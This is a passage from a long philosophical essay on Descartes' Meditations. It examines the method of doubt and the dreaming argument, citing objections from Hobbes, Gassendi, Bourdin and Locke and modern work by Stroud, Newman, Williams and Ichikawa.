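# Descartes' Meditations and local skeptical arguments about dreaming, other minds and induction

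## What Descartes set out to do by doubting

Philosophical skepticism is the view that people do not know certain things they ordinarily take themselves to know. A skeptic might hold, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, that we do not know that the sun will come out tomorrow. It is not skepticism to admit that we do not know whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, since people do not ordinarily think they know that. Philosophers have made skeptical arguments about whether they are awake, whether other people have minds, and whether the future will resemble the past. Some of the most famous open the *Meditations*, a short Latin book by the French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes (1596–1650). Descartes was not a skeptic, and he set out the arguments in order to get past them.

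Descartes' *Meditations on First Philosophy* appeared in Paris in 1641. In its six meditations, a first-person narrator thinks alone over what the text presents as successive days. Commentators call the narrator "the meditator" to distinguish him from Descartes, who by 1641 had made up his mind about many things that still confuse the narrator. Before publication, Descartes and his friend Marin Mersenne, a well-connected friar, sent the book to other philosophers and theologians for criticism. Thomas Hobbes, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Gassendi were among those who responded. The first edition included six sets of objections with Descartes' replies, and the Amsterdam edition of 1642 added a seventh set, by the Jesuit Bourdin. In his replies, Descartes answered several of the complaints that readers still make about the book.

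Descartes says he doubted because he had accepted many falsehoods since childhood and had built other beliefs on them. To establish anything firm and lasting in the sciences, he would have to demolish all of it once in his life and start again. He had another reason that he kept out of the text. Michael Moriarty, who edited and translated Descartes for Oxford, points to letters in which Descartes told Mersenne that the book contained all the principles of his physics, and asked him not to mention it. He hoped that readers loyal to Aristotle would absorb these principles before noticing that they destroyed Aristotle's. According to Descartes' physics, bodies have size, shape and motion, but nothing that resembles the colors and tastes we perceive. Readers who trust the senses on such questions will not accept that, so he had to remove that trust first. Scholars also cite the revival of ancient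 skepticism in Montaigne's essays and the unbelievers of 1620s Paris, and Moriarty doubts that any one of these motives explains the whole book.

### The method of doubt

Descartes decides to withhold assent from any opinion that is not entirely certain, just as he would from one that is plainly false. "Any reason for doubt" is therefore enough to set an opinion aside, and he does not have to show that all his opinions are false, which would be hopeless. He also does not need to examine them one by one, because most of them rest on a few principles, such as that the senses are trustworthy, and he can set them aside by doubting those principles.

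A reason for doubt, in this sense, shows only that the grounds for an opinion do not settle whether it is true. Someone who has such a reason can still think the opinion likely, and Descartes calls his old opinions very probable and much more reasonable to believe than to deny. He withdraws his assent from them for the length of the inquiry. In a later letter, which Jonathan Bennett's English version prints with the exchange between Gassendi and Descartes in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), he describes a policy of neither affirming nor denying what he had affirmed or denied before until he has examined it afresh. At the end of the First Meditation he goes further and resolves to pretend for a time that his old opinions are false. He does this to counteract habit, which keeps drawing him back to them.

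Descartes also keeps the method out of practical life, because we must often choose between alternatives we know nothing about, and waiting for certainty would be mad. Lex Newman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997), cites Descartes' example of a man who starves to death because he is not certain that his food is free of poison. Descartes wrote to Gassendi that the ancient skeptics whose friends had to stop them from walking off precipices deserved to be laughed at.

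Bourdin complained at length about this wholesale rejection of opinions, and Descartes explained it to him with a basket of apples. If a man fears that some of his apples are rotten and that the rot will spread, he will tip them all out, then inspect each one and put back only the sound ones. Newman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason for emptying the basket first: an opinion may look unshakable only because it depends on another that nobody has examined. For example, a man may feel sure that his table is brown only because he hasn't yet questioned his eyesight.

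The comparison with a basket of apples makes the method look easier than it is, because people cannot discard opinions at will. Descartes recognizes this in the same letter, where he says that we cannot decide to doubt until we have some reason for doubting. That is why the First Meditation consists largely of reasons for doubt.

### Pretended doubt and excessive doubt

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought Descartes' exercise in doubt was a sham. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he argued that nobody can begin with complete doubt. We begin with the prejudices we have, and no maxim will remove them, because it does not occur to us that they can be questioned. A person may find a reason to doubt something in the course of his studies, but then he doubts it for that reason and not because Descartes told him to. Peirce concluded that we should not "pretend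 to doubt in philosophy what we do not doubt ...".

The remark about the maxim is wrong about what Descartes did. The maxim only tells the meditator what to do once he has found a reason for doubt, and he then goes looking for reasons. The charge of pretense is harder to answer. Descartes concedes in his synopsis of the book that no one of sound mind ever seriously doubted that there is a world or that human beings have bodies. Yet he also told Gassendi that he was entirely serious when he treated the testimony of the senses as uncertain. The two statements are compatible if he was serious about his verdict on the grounds of his beliefs. An auditor can likewise report that a company's books do not prove it solvent without worrying about the company. Peirce could still answer that a remote possibility of error is no "positive reason" for doubt, and Descartes' reasons do not meet that objection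 unless they are good ones.

Peirce also predicted that anyone who follows the method will not be satisfied until he has formally recovered every belief he formally gave up, which would make the method as useless as going to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. The *Meditations* itself is a counterexample, because in the Sixth Meditation Descartes recovers his belief in bodies but not his belief that they have the colors and tastes he had seemed to sense in them. He adds that his proofs of a material world interest him mainly because they are less firm than his proofs about God and his own mind.

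Gassendi approved of Descartes' project but objected to his method. He asked why Descartes could not say simply and briefly that his previous knowledge was uncertain, and later pick out what proved true. Treating everything as false seemed to Gassendi like replacing an old prejudice with a new one. It had also driven Descartes to imagine a deceiving God and to pretend that he was asleep, when he could have pointed to the weakness of human nature. Gassendi added that nobody would believe Descartes had really convinced himself that everything he had known was false.

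Descartes replied that a brief declaration changes nothing, because people readily agree to give up their preconceived opinions but then don't count anything they have already accepted as preconceived. He thought that blaming our errors on the weakness of our nature is no more useful than saying that we make mistakes because we are prone to them, and that we do better to examine the particular circumstances in which we could go wrong. He defended supposing things false by comparing it to straightening a curved stick by bending it the other way, and he noted that astronomers imagine circles in the sky without deceiving anyone. Newman compares skeptical doubts to bulldozers. A boulder will stop a light bulldozer just as bedrock will, so a builder needs a heavy one to find out which she has struck.

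This is a good answer for someone who wants bedrock certainty, but Bourdin denied that anyone does. He wrote that people are content to know that God exists as surely as they know that two and three make five, and that looking for greater certainty is a waste of effort. The bulldozer analogy doesn't answer him, because the case for such strong doubt depends on how much certainty we require for knowledge.

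### Knowledge, certainty and the width of a doubt

Descartes set a high standard for knowledge. In a letter of May 1640 to his follower Regius, he distinguished conviction (*persuasio*), which leaves some reason that might lead us to doubt, from knowledge in the strict sense (*scientia*), which is conviction based on a reason so strong that no stronger reason can ever shake it. Newman calls the latter perfect knowledge. Oddly, the definition does not mention truth. Since it rules out any future reason for doubt, a belief that nobody has yet managed to shake may still be mere conviction, and even the proofs of expert geometers may fall short of *scientia*.

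Newman tentatively thinks that Descartes was also willing to speak of knowledge at lower standards. If so, a meditator who lacks perfect knowledge that he is sitting by a fire may still know it by a lower standard. Readers who slip into concluding that he doesn't know it at all will find the Meditations much more alarming than it is.

The word "certain" also has two senses. A person is psychologically certain of a claim when she is unable to doubt it, and epistemically certain when her grounds leave no possibility of error. Moon, in *Certainty*, mentions Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Conversely, according to the entry on certainty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may hold a belief that has the highest possible standing without realizing this, and so feel less confident than she is entitled to feel. Descartes wanted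 both kinds of certainty together. He sought perceptions so clear that he could not help assenting to them, because he saw a contradiction in denying them. For ordinary life he accepted something less, which he called moral certainty.

Most epistemologists are fallibilists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*, and they tend not to be skeptics. They hold that one can know something on grounds that do not rule out every possibility of error. In Feldman's formulation, which *Epistemic Fallibilism* quotes, the knower's evidence need not be logically conclusive. On this view, a woman who has just read the departure board knows when her train leaves, although boards are sometimes wrong. Infallibilism is the denial of this view. Its best-known modern defender, Peter Unger, compared "know" with "flat" and "empty", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary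 Skepticism* recounts. No road is perfectly flat and no refrigerator is perfectly empty, since it always contains air. Unger argued that, in the same way, nobody strictly speaking knows anything. A skeptical argument that needs infallibilism will therefore persuade few philosophers, so it matters whether the argument could work with a lower standard.

Many skeptical arguments start from a skeptical scenario (often called a "skeptical hypothesis"), which is a possibility in which a person would lack some knowledge she thinks she has and could not tell the difference. Her belief need not be false in the scenario. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demon gives a bodiless victim the experience of seeing her own hands while dangling some unattached hands in front of her. She correctly believes that there are hands there, but she does not know it. To get from a scenario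 to a conclusion about ordinary knowledge, skeptics often rely on closure, the principle that whoever knows one thing is in a position to know what follows from it. For example, someone who knows that she is sitting down is in a position to know that she is not standing up. Some philosophers reject closure.

Skeptical arguments differ in how much knowledge they would take away. A single-claim argument concerns one belief, for instance that the animal in this enclosure is a zebra. A domain-wide argument concerns a whole kind of belief, such as every belief about the future or about what other people think, and leaves the rest standing. Both are local. A global argument concerns all, or nearly all, of what we think we know.

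Authors draw the line between "local" and "global" in different places. An introductory OpenStax textbook classes doubt about the whole external world as global and doubt about morality or religion as local. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three ascending grades: doubt about induction, doubt about the external world (which spares our knowledge of our own minds), and doubt about everything. Smith's *Scepticism by a Thousand Cuts* considers the kind of error an argument posits as well as the amount of knowledge at stake. Global arguments posit massive deception, and local ones posit something more mundane. These criteria can conflict, since a doubt about all predictions would undermine an enormous amount of our knowledge without requiring a deceiver. It is therefore safer to ask what knowledge a particular argument would leave intact than to rely on the label.

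### The order of doubts in the First Meditation

Descartes moves from narrow doubts to wide ones. The senses sometimes deceive us about things that are tiny or far away, but this gives the meditator no reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe with a paper in his hands. Mad people are wrong even about things that close, and believe that they are kings, or pumpkins, or made of glass. The meditator dismisses the comparison, since he would seem just as mad if he took them as his model. But he sleeps every night, and has dreamed that he was sitting by this same fire, and been convinced of it, when he was undressed and in bed. Dreaming casts doubt on physics, astronomy and medicine, which study composite things, but seemingly not on arithmetic and geometry, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. Then he considers that an all-powerful God, whom he later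 replaces with a malicious demon, could make him go wrong even there. He has no reply to this, and admits that he can raise a doubt about any of his former beliefs.

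## Sitting by the fire: the argument from dreaming

The dreaming passage fills only two paragraphs of Descartes' *First Meditation*. It starts with claims the meditator thinks he cannot doubt: that he is in this place, sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, and holding this piece of paper. He learned all this from his senses, which he has just said make errors about things that are small or far away. The paper is right in front of him, so he has picked conditions in which his senses ought to be at their best. The only people he can think of who are wrong about such things are mad.

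Then he remembers that he is a man and therefore sleeps, and that in dreams he sees the same things mad people imagine when awake, and sometimes less likely ones. Commentators disagree about why he drops madness and keeps dreaming. Forsman (2021), in *Of Dreams, Demons, and Whirlpools*, argues that madness is a poor reason for doubt because Descartes regards it as a defect of the brain that afflicts only some people and leaves the healthy as a standard, whereas everyone dreams. Newman (1994), in *Descartes on Unknown Faculties and Our Knowledge of the External World*, thinks the meditator feared that his perceptions might be no better connected to real things than a madman's, not that he was mad himself. On this reading, dreams make the same point with an example every reader knows at first hand. Both accounts imply that Descartes can leave out madness without weakening the argument.

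The meditator next asks how often he has dreamt that he was dressed and sitting by this very fire, when he was lying undressed in bed. The dream must be ordinary to trouble him, because his present experience is nothing like a dream of flying over Paris.

Descartes first resists the idea that he might be dreaming. He says that he is looking at the paper with eyes wide awake, that the head he moves is not asleep, and that he stretches out his hand on purpose and feels it. He adds that what happens in sleep is not so distinct. This test seems to succeed, but then he recalls that similar illusions have fooled him in sleep before. When he thinks those cases over, he sees that there are "no certain marks" by which he could ever tell waking from sleep. The test fails because he could have got the same result in a dream.

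He is so astonished that he can almost persuade himself that he is dreaming, but he never concludes that he is asleep. When he goes on to treat his moving head and hands as illusions, he is only supposing that they are. Simpson, in *The Dream Argument and Descartes' First Meditation*, thinks the argument fails but agrees that Descartes means to establish at least the possibility that we are dreaming.

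### The argument in steps

Stroud (1984), in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism*, makes explicit several steps that the meditator passes over. With these filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The meditator's belief that he is by the fire holding a piece of paper is as good as any belief about his surroundings that the senses could give him.
2. He could have an experience just like his present one in a dream.
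3. If he were dreaming that he is sitting by the fire, he would not thereby know that he is, even if he happened to be right.
4. So he knows through his senses that he is sitting by the fire only if he knows that he is not dreaming it.
5. No certain mark distinguishes waking from dreaming, so he does not know that he is not dreaming.
6. Therefore he does not know through his senses that he is sitting by the fire.
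7. Therefore he does not know anything about his surroundings through his senses.

Step 3 contains the word "thereby" because a sleeper does not lose all his knowledge. Stroud imagines a physicist who dreams that things are just as his physics describes them. He still knows his physics, but not because of the dream. Stroud argues that this does not protect knowledge of the world, because the physicist could only have learned physics through his senses if at some time he had known what was going on around him, and the argument applies to that time too. It therefore applies to everything he has learned through his senses, as well as to his beliefs about the present. Davies, in *The Modes of Descartes’ First Meditation*, similarly observes that on one reading of what a dream is, the doubt threatens every belief about the past.

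Much depends on step 4, which does not follow from step 3 by logic alone. Nobody learns the time by looking at a stopped clock. Yet we don't usually think that a person must know that a clock is running before they can learn the time from it. It seems enough that it is running. Stroud thinks that nobody could ever meet the condition in step 4, so we must either reject that step or admit that we can never know that we are not dreaming.

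How alarming the conclusion is depends on what "know" means. Stroud takes the conclusion at face value and writes that with this thought Descartes "has lost the whole world". The First Meditation claims less, since the meditator still calls his old opinions highly probable after he has finished doubting them. His method requires only some reason for doubt, and a dream he cannot rule out is one. Steps 4 and 5 are therefore quite plausible if they concern perfect knowledge. To show that the meditator lacks even everyday knowledge that he is by the fire, a skeptic would have to defend step 4 for that kind of knowledge, which is much harder.

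### How alike dreams and waking life have to be

Step 2 is a version of what Newman calls the Similarity Thesis, the claim that dreams at their best are like waking experience in quality. He distinguishes two forms of it in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. In the strong form, some dreams seem just like waking life even when we look back on them after waking. In the weak form, they seem that way only while we are having them.

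The strong form depends on what people remember of their dreams. A reader who remembers all her dreams as hazy and disjointed has a reason to reject it. She can still accept the weak form, which requires only that the dreams fooled her at the time, and most people will admit that. But the weak form is harder to build an argument on. If dreams seem like waking life only because sleepers are poor judges, a person who is awake may still be able to tell that she is. Newman suggests that the doubt is arguably just as powerful either way. That seems right only if the skeptic can explain why a waking person is no better than a sleeper at telling whether she is awake.

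Newman finds the strong form in the First Meditation, citing the phrase "exactly similar thoughts" in the Cambridge translation. Veitch's older translation has only "similar illusions", so it would be unwise to rely on the word "exactly". The meditator's reasoning is better evidence. He takes himself to be awake, attentively compares his dreams with waking life in hindsight, and still finds no certain mark to tell them apart.

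Stroud thinks the meditator needs only the thought that he could now be dreaming, and that if he were, he would not know that he is by the fire. The meditator need not rely on memory, because he would have the same worry if he had never dreamt about fires or paper, or had never dreamt at all. Stroud admits he cannot prove that we could dream of anything that might happen, but he thinks we must grant that a person could dream of sitting by a fire.

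No report of hazy dreams can refute this version. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) notes that philosophers typically present deception by dreams as something that regularly happens, while they often treat the case of a brain that scientists keep in a vat and feed with experiences as a mere logical possibility. A skeptic who appeals only to the possibility of dreaming loses that advantage over the vat case.

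### Dreaming now and dreaming always

So far the doubt concerns the present moment. Newman calls it the Now Dreaming Doubt, and it is based on the passage in the First Meditation where the meditator finds no certain marks to distinguish being awake from dreaming. For all he knows, he is dreaming now. He may still assume that he is awake at other times and that there is a real bed to wake up in.

Newman finds a further argument in Descartes, which he calls the Always Dreaming Doubt. Even if the meditator is awake, he can still question what causes his waking experience. In the Third Meditation, he is by the fire again and notices that he feels its heat whether he wants to or not. He used to infer that the heat must come from something outside him, but the inference is weak because some of his own impulses also go against his will. Perhaps, he thinks, a faculty he does not yet know about produces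 these ideas without outside help, as he has always supposed happens in dreams. Looking back on his doubts in the Sixth Meditation, he says that he could imagine having in sleep any sensory experience he had ever thought he was having while awake. Since he did not believe that what he seemed to perceive in sleep came from outside him, he saw no reason to believe it of what he perceived when awake.

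Newman's paper of 1994 sets this out formally. Slightly simplified, the steps are these:

1. If two kinds of experience are indistinguishable in quality, and I have reason to think that one kind arises in an untrustworthy way, then I have reason to worry that the other does too.
2. Some experiences that I take to be unreal, such as dreams, are indistinguishable in quality from those that I take to be normal and waking.
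3. Some unknown faculty within me may produce those unreal experiences without any help from outside.
4. So I have reason to worry that such a faculty also produces my waking experiences.

Both doubts rely on the Similarity Thesis. The Now Dreaming Doubt is that any one of my experiences may be delusive, and the Always Dreaming Doubt is that all of them may be delusive together. The second does not follow from the first, though people easily infer it. In a lottery that must have a winner, any ticket may lose, but the tickets cannot all lose. Someone can likewise admit that any given experience may be a dream and still insist that most are not. The Always Dreaming Doubt therefore needs its own premise about causes, and it calls into question whether there is a material world at all.

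Newman admits that most commentators do not read Descartes this way. On the usual reading, the meditator doubts the existence of bodies only when he imagines a deceiver. But Newman has good evidence from outside the First Meditation. When Descartes proves that bodies exist, he first argues that no hidden faculty in his own mind produces his sensations, and only then appeals to God's honesty. That separate step would be strange if only a deceiver had raised the doubt. Descartes' earlier *Discourse on the Method* (1637) also contains no deceiver, yet he resolves there, because of dreams, to pretend that nothing that had ever entered his mind was truer than a dream. According to Moriarty's introduction to the *Meditations*, Descartes told a correspondent that he had toned down the skeptical arguments in the *Discourse* because they did not suit a general readership.

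The First Meditation fits the usual reading better. Even while supposing he is asleep, the meditator insists that bodily nature in general must be real, and he doesn't ask whether there might be no earth or sky until he has introduced an all-powerful God. The Always Dreaming Doubt seems to be Descartes' own, but someone who read only the First Meditation would probably miss it.

### Whether the argument refutes itself

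A common objection is that we cannot say that dreams resemble waking experience without comparing the two, and cannot compare them unless we can tell which is which. But the argument concludes that we cannot tell which is which, so if the conclusion is true, it seems nobody could be in a position to assert the premise. Simpson connects this with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle's remark about illusions in general, that nobody can sensibly call a coin counterfeit unless there are genuine coins to compare it with.

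Newman's answer relies on the wording of the Sixth Meditation, where the meditator speaks of every sensory experience he has ever *thought* he was having while awake, and says that he can also *think of himself* as having it while asleep. To say this, he only has to sort his experiences into waking and dreaming, as everyone does, whether or not he sorts them correctly. An art dealer could notice in the same way that the paintings she has filed as originals look just like those she has filed as copies, and begin to wonder whether she filed them correctly.

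Simpson accepts that the meditator can consistently find that no certain marks distinguish dreaming from waking, because he can start from the common-sense distinction and test it. Simpson thinks the meditator contradicts himself afterwards, when he infers that he may be dreaming and that his experiences may be illusions. If nothing certain separates dreaming from waking, then nothing certain shows that the two words differ in meaning, and he must treat them as synonyms. He then has no more right to say that he is dreaming than that he is awake. Nor can he say that dreams are illusory, since we learned that by contrasting them with waking life. Someone could equally argue that we are awake, that waking experience is accurate, and that our dreams are therefore accurate too.

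This goes too far, because we can be unable to tell which of two words applies and still know that they differ in meaning. When a tossed coin lands under a cup, nobody can tell whether it shows heads or tails, but "heads" and "tails" are not synonyms. Simpson's rival argument does not undermine the dreaming argument either. By his own account, Descartes needs only the possibility that we are dreaming, which is compatible with the possibility that we are awake. Stroud's version does not use the premise that dreams are illusory. It requires only that dreaming something is not a way of knowing it.

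The objection has more force against the Always Dreaming Doubt, which does rely on the belief that dreams have no outside cause. Presumably the meditator formed that belief by waking up and looking around, and he now distrusts what he sees when he does that. In his reply to Bourdin, Descartes says that reasons can be strong enough to compel doubt even though they are themselves doubtful, in which case we should not keep them afterwards. So the meditator can use one of his old opinions to unsettle the others and then discard it with them. Ryle's coin example does not rule this out, because it shows at most that a person needs some idea of a genuine coin, which he could have without ever having held one.

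Tweyman (2023), in *Argumentum ex Cartesio*, defends Descartes differently. He concedes that the criticism would succeed if the *Meditations* were a logical search for first principles, but denies that it is one. He thinks the doubt is hyperbolic, meaning that it goes beyond what reason can approve, and that Descartes uses it to free readers from the influence of the senses. This defense concedes too much, because the meditator says that he doubts for "cogent and maturely considered reasons", and a reader who saw that the argument contradicted itself would have no reason left to distrust her senses.

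### What a dream leaves standing

Supposing that he is asleep, the meditator looks for something that must still be real. He compares dream images to paintings. A painter who invents a siren or a satyr only mixes the limbs of different animals, and even if he invented something wholly new, its colors would still be real. Similarly, the meditator reasons, the hands and head he sees may be imaginary, but hands and heads in general must exist for him to dream of them. He then concedes that even these general things may be imaginary, but not the simpler things from which he composes all his images, true or false. Among these he lists bodily nature in general, extension, shape, quantity, number, place and time.

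Simpson objects that the meditator has no right to this comparison, because we know that dreams borrow from reality by comparing them with waking life, which the meditator has just put in doubt. Simpson suspects that Descartes had other uses for the passage. It accustoms readers to the idea that we perceive pictures of things instead of the things themselves. And although the painter's colors stand for what is real, the list of simple things leaves out color and includes only mathematical items, as Descartes' physics requires.

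The case for arithmetic and geometry is stronger because it does not rest on where dream images come from. Unlike physics and medicine, these sciences hardly depend on whether their objects exist in nature. Two and three make five, and a square has four sides, whether the meditator is awake or asleep.

Even if a sum stays true while someone sleeps, the sleeper may not know it, because people make mistakes in dreams and feel sure of them. Bourdin objected along these lines that a dreamer may seem to have a clear and distinct idea that is in fact false. Descartes held in the Fifth Meditation that whatever is clearly present to his intellect is true even if he is dreaming. If he is right, the argument from dreaming is domain-wide and not global. It casts doubt on beliefs that rest on the senses, but not on mathematics or, as Stroud points out, on his knowledge of how things appear to him.

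### An old argument and what Descartes did with it

Hobbes accepted the argument but complained that it was old. In the third set of objections, printed with Descartes' replies in Bennett's English version, he remarked that Plato and other ancient philosophers had discussed the uncertainty of the senses, and that everyone knows how hard it is to tell waking from dreaming. He was sorry to see so original a thinker publish such material. Descartes replied that he had not offered the arguments as new. He wanted to prepare his readers to think about the intellect apart from bodies, to answer the doubts later in the book, and to show how firmly his own truths withstood them. He said he could no more leave the arguments out than a medical writer could leave out the description of a disease he wants to cure.

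Hobbes was right that doubts about dreaming were old. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates mentions dreams along with disease and insanity as sources of false perception, in a discussion which concludes that knowledge cannot be defined as perception. Sextus Empiricus, the main surviving source for the ancient Pyrrhonist skeptics, argued that things appear differently to people asleep and people awake, and that what we see in a dream is unreal only relative to waking life. This was one of a long list of contrasts he presented so that readers would suspend judgment. Montaigne wrote in the sixteenth century that the soul uses all its faculties in dreams as it does by day, and asked whether our waking might be another kind of sleep.

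The closest ancient model for the Always Dreaming Doubt is in Cicero's *Academica*, as Newman shows. The Stoics believed that some perceptions guarantee their own truth. Their opponents in Plato's Academy answered that the mind can set itself in motion, as it does in dreams and madness, and may thereby produce perceptions no different from true ones. As a comparison, they pointed out that people shiver and turn pale both at frightening things in front of them and at fears in their own minds, and that nothing distinguishes the two kinds of shivering.

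Descartes changed how the argument works. The Pyrrhonists set two appearances against each other and found no way to choose between them, so dreams had as good a claim as waking life. Descartes assumes that dreams deceive and asks whether he is dreaming now. He also applies the doubt to an especially favorable experience, whereas the older skeptics tended to mention dreams briefly among many other illusions. And he demands more certainty than some of his predecessors did. According to Forsman, the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan knew that sleepers judge absent things to be present, but offered no way to tell dreaming from waking. Buridan did not think he needed one, because the senses work reliably in the ordinary course of nature, and he considered that certain enough for science.

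Scholars disagree about whether Descartes also widened the doubt. The historian of philosophy Myles Burnyeat argued that no ancient skeptic had wondered whether all our experience might be false and there might be no external world. Newman disagrees, citing Augustine, who says that the Academic skeptic Carneades used madness and dreams to raise doubt about the existence of the world. Augustine thought he could contain the problem because we can tell dreams from genuine perceptions in retrospect. That doesn't help the meditator, who wants to know whether he is awake while he is still holding the paper.

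## Whether a person can tell that they are awake

At the end of the *Meditations*, Descartes' meditator concludes that he can tell he is awake. He now finds his doubts of the past few days ridiculous, especially the doubt about sleep, because his memory never connects his dreams to the rest of his life as it does his waking experiences. If someone suddenly appeared and then vanished, and he could not see where the person had come from or gone, he would reasonably suspect an apparition or a vision created by his own brain. But when he notices where things come from, where they are and when they arrive, and can connect them to the rest of his life without a gap, he is certain that he is awake.

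This is the coherence test. It is meant to overturn step 5 of the argument from dreaming, the claim that no certain mark distinguishes waking from dreaming. In the First Meditation, the meditator looked for such a mark in the experience itself, in how distinctly he felt his hand move. He now looks at how the experience fits with others, which requires memory. He needs a reason to trust his memory, so the test comes late in the book, after he believes he has proved that God exists and is no deceiver. From this he infers that if his senses, memory and understanding all agree about something, he is not mistaken about it. He admits that people often have to act before they can check so thoroughly.

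### Dreaming that one has passed the test

Hobbes asked whether a man who wonders if he is dreaming could dream that his dream fits in with a long series of past events. Descartes, in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, answered that a dreamer cannot really connect his dream with past events, although he may dream that he does, and that he will easily see his mistake when he wakes up. The second point does not help someone who wants to know now whether he is awake. The first is better than it looks, because Hobbes' dreamer has only dreamed of making the connection. But Descartes does not explain how the meditator can tell whether he has made the connection or only dreamed that he has.

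Hobbes also raised a problem about atheists, because Descartes held that all certainty depends on knowing God. It seemed to Hobbes that either an atheist cannot use his memory to work out that he is awake, or people can know that they are awake without knowing God. Descartes replied that an atheist can infer from his memory that he is awake, but cannot be sure that this test is good enough to rule out a mistake. This suggests that the test could give an atheist everyday knowledge that he is awake, even if he must know God to have perfect knowledge of it.

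Bourdin raised the same difficulty for the intellect, objecting that ideas in a dream may only seem clear and distinct. Descartes replied that only careful people can distinguish what they clearly and distinctly perceive from what merely seems clear. Moriarty thinks Bourdin's criticism was sharper than Descartes acknowledged. In both replies, Descartes distinguishes a real achievement from a dreamed one and leaves it to the meditator to tell them apart.

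Descartes' claim that memory never connects dreams with the rest of life is roughly right about most dreams, but "never" is false. Research on how bizarre dreams are supports his remark that people and things in them come and go without explanation. However, *A non-neurodegenerative REM parasomnia with immersive dreaming and dream-reality confusion* describes a woman in her late thirties who, four to six times a week for seven years, had dreams she could not distinguish from waking life. They were mostly about routine work and chores. She might dream a whole working day, including the commute, and she called her sleep a "second shift". After waking she often could not say whether a conversation had really taken place, so she checked her text messages and emails.

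Such confusion is common among people with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes severe daytime sleepiness and disturbs dreaming sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Wamsley and colleagues (2014), reports that these patients' false beliefs from unrecognized dreams can last for days or weeks, and that some patients act on them, occasionally with legal consequences. A literature review, *Narcolepsy and emotional experience*, found that patients who have narcolepsy with cataplexy (sudden muscle weakness) were much more likely than healthy people to report mistaking dreams for true memories. In interviews for *The burden of narcolepsy symptoms from patients’ perspective*, some patients described waking from a dream, going back to sleep and having the same dream continue.

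These cases support the strong form of the Similarity Thesis, that some dreams seem like waking life even in retrospect. They give less support to the Now Dreaming Doubt. The woman with the text messages was unsure what had happened earlier, but she does not seem to have doubted that she was awake while she checked her phone. She was using a version of the coherence test, with written records in place of the memory that Descartes relied on.

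### Putting a hand in the furnace

John Locke, writing in 1689, had a simpler test. He suggested that anyone who thinks he is only dreaming the heat of a glass furnace should put his hand into it, and he may be "wakened into a certainty greater than he could wish". If dreams cannot hurt, then anyone in pain is awake. This contradicts step 2 of the argument, that the meditator could have an experience just like his present one in a dream. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* notes that Descartes needs dreams to be "protean", or able to imitate any waking experience, and that Locke thought they could not imitate pain.

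Locke was probably wrong to think that people don't feel pain in dreams. Researchers have looked for pain in dream diaries and enlisted lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming. Zadra and colleagues (1998) and LaBerge and DeGracia (2000) found that sharp, localized pains occur in dreams, but rarely. Locke could answer that nobody has shown that a dreamer can feel the prolonged agony of a hand in a furnace. That may be true, but his test would then help only people in agony, so it would not help Descartes' meditator, who is sitting comfortably by the fire.

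A weaker version of the test avoids this problem. If pinches nearly always hurt people who are awake and seldom hurt dreamers, a painful pinch is good evidence of being awake. The diaries don't quite establish that pinches seldom hurt dreamers, since pain may be rare in dreams only because people seldom dream of being hurt. Even a reliable pinch test would not give the meditator the perfect knowledge he wants, because a painful pinch would not be a certain mark of being awake.

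Locke thought our evidence for external things is as certain as our pleasure and pain, and that we have no reason to care about any greater certainty. Descartes could agree with this as advice for living, since he had kept his doubts out of practical life from the start.

### Why the sleeper's failure need not be ours

The coherence test and the furnace are both attempts to find something that a dream could not imitate. In his 1978 book on Descartes, the English philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether we need one. A dreamer cannot tell that he is dreaming, but it does not follow that a person who is awake cannot tell that he is awake. Hobbes had come close to this idea in 1651, ten years after he objected to the coherence test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view was that sleepers are too absorbed in their dreams to notice the absurdity, but people who are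 awake can notice that it has gone.

Ichikawa writes in *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams?* that when he has had too much to drink, he sometimes cannot tell that he has. It does not follow that he can never tell, and when he is completely sober, he easily knows that he is. He borrows a starker example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. If a truck had killed you this morning, you could not now tell that you were dead. But you are alive and reading this, and you can tell that no truck killed you.

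The obvious objection is that a sober man has evidence that he is sober, since he may remember drinking only water. The meditator wants to know what evidence he has that he would lack in a dream, and these examples do not tell him. The philosopher Jennifer Windt presses this point in a passage that Ichikawa quotes. She argues that if some dreams are realistic enough to convince dreamers they are awake, she can never be sure that she is awake now, even if such dreams are rare.

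Ichikawa thinks Windt assumes that experiences that feel the same are equally good evidence. He rejects this because he thinks a waking person's evidence can include the perception itself, which a dreamer lacks. Windt also objects that Descartes' rule about clear and distinct perception is unusable, because only true perceptions count as clear and distinct, and we cannot tell from the inside whether we have applied the rule correctly. Ichikawa replies that nobody can see that a plane has landed unless it has landed, yet only a radical skeptic would conclude that we can never tell whether we see this.

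We can accept Williams's point without settling whether Ichikawa is right about evidence, which is a question about perception in general and would arise even if nobody ever dreamed. The meditator remembers being fooled by similar illusions in his sleep and so gives up his belief that he is awake. But that memory is evidence only about how well he judges when asleep, not when awake, so he needs a further reason to accept step 5.

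If the meditator wants perfect knowledge, or *scientia*, he may have a reason to doubt that he is awake. He has been just as sure in dreams as he is now, and as long as that thought can still unsettle him, his conviction falls short of *scientia*. Williams's point is therefore much more useful for defending the meditator's everyday knowledge that he is by the fire than for defending a claim to *scientia*.

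### Whether dreams are experiences at all

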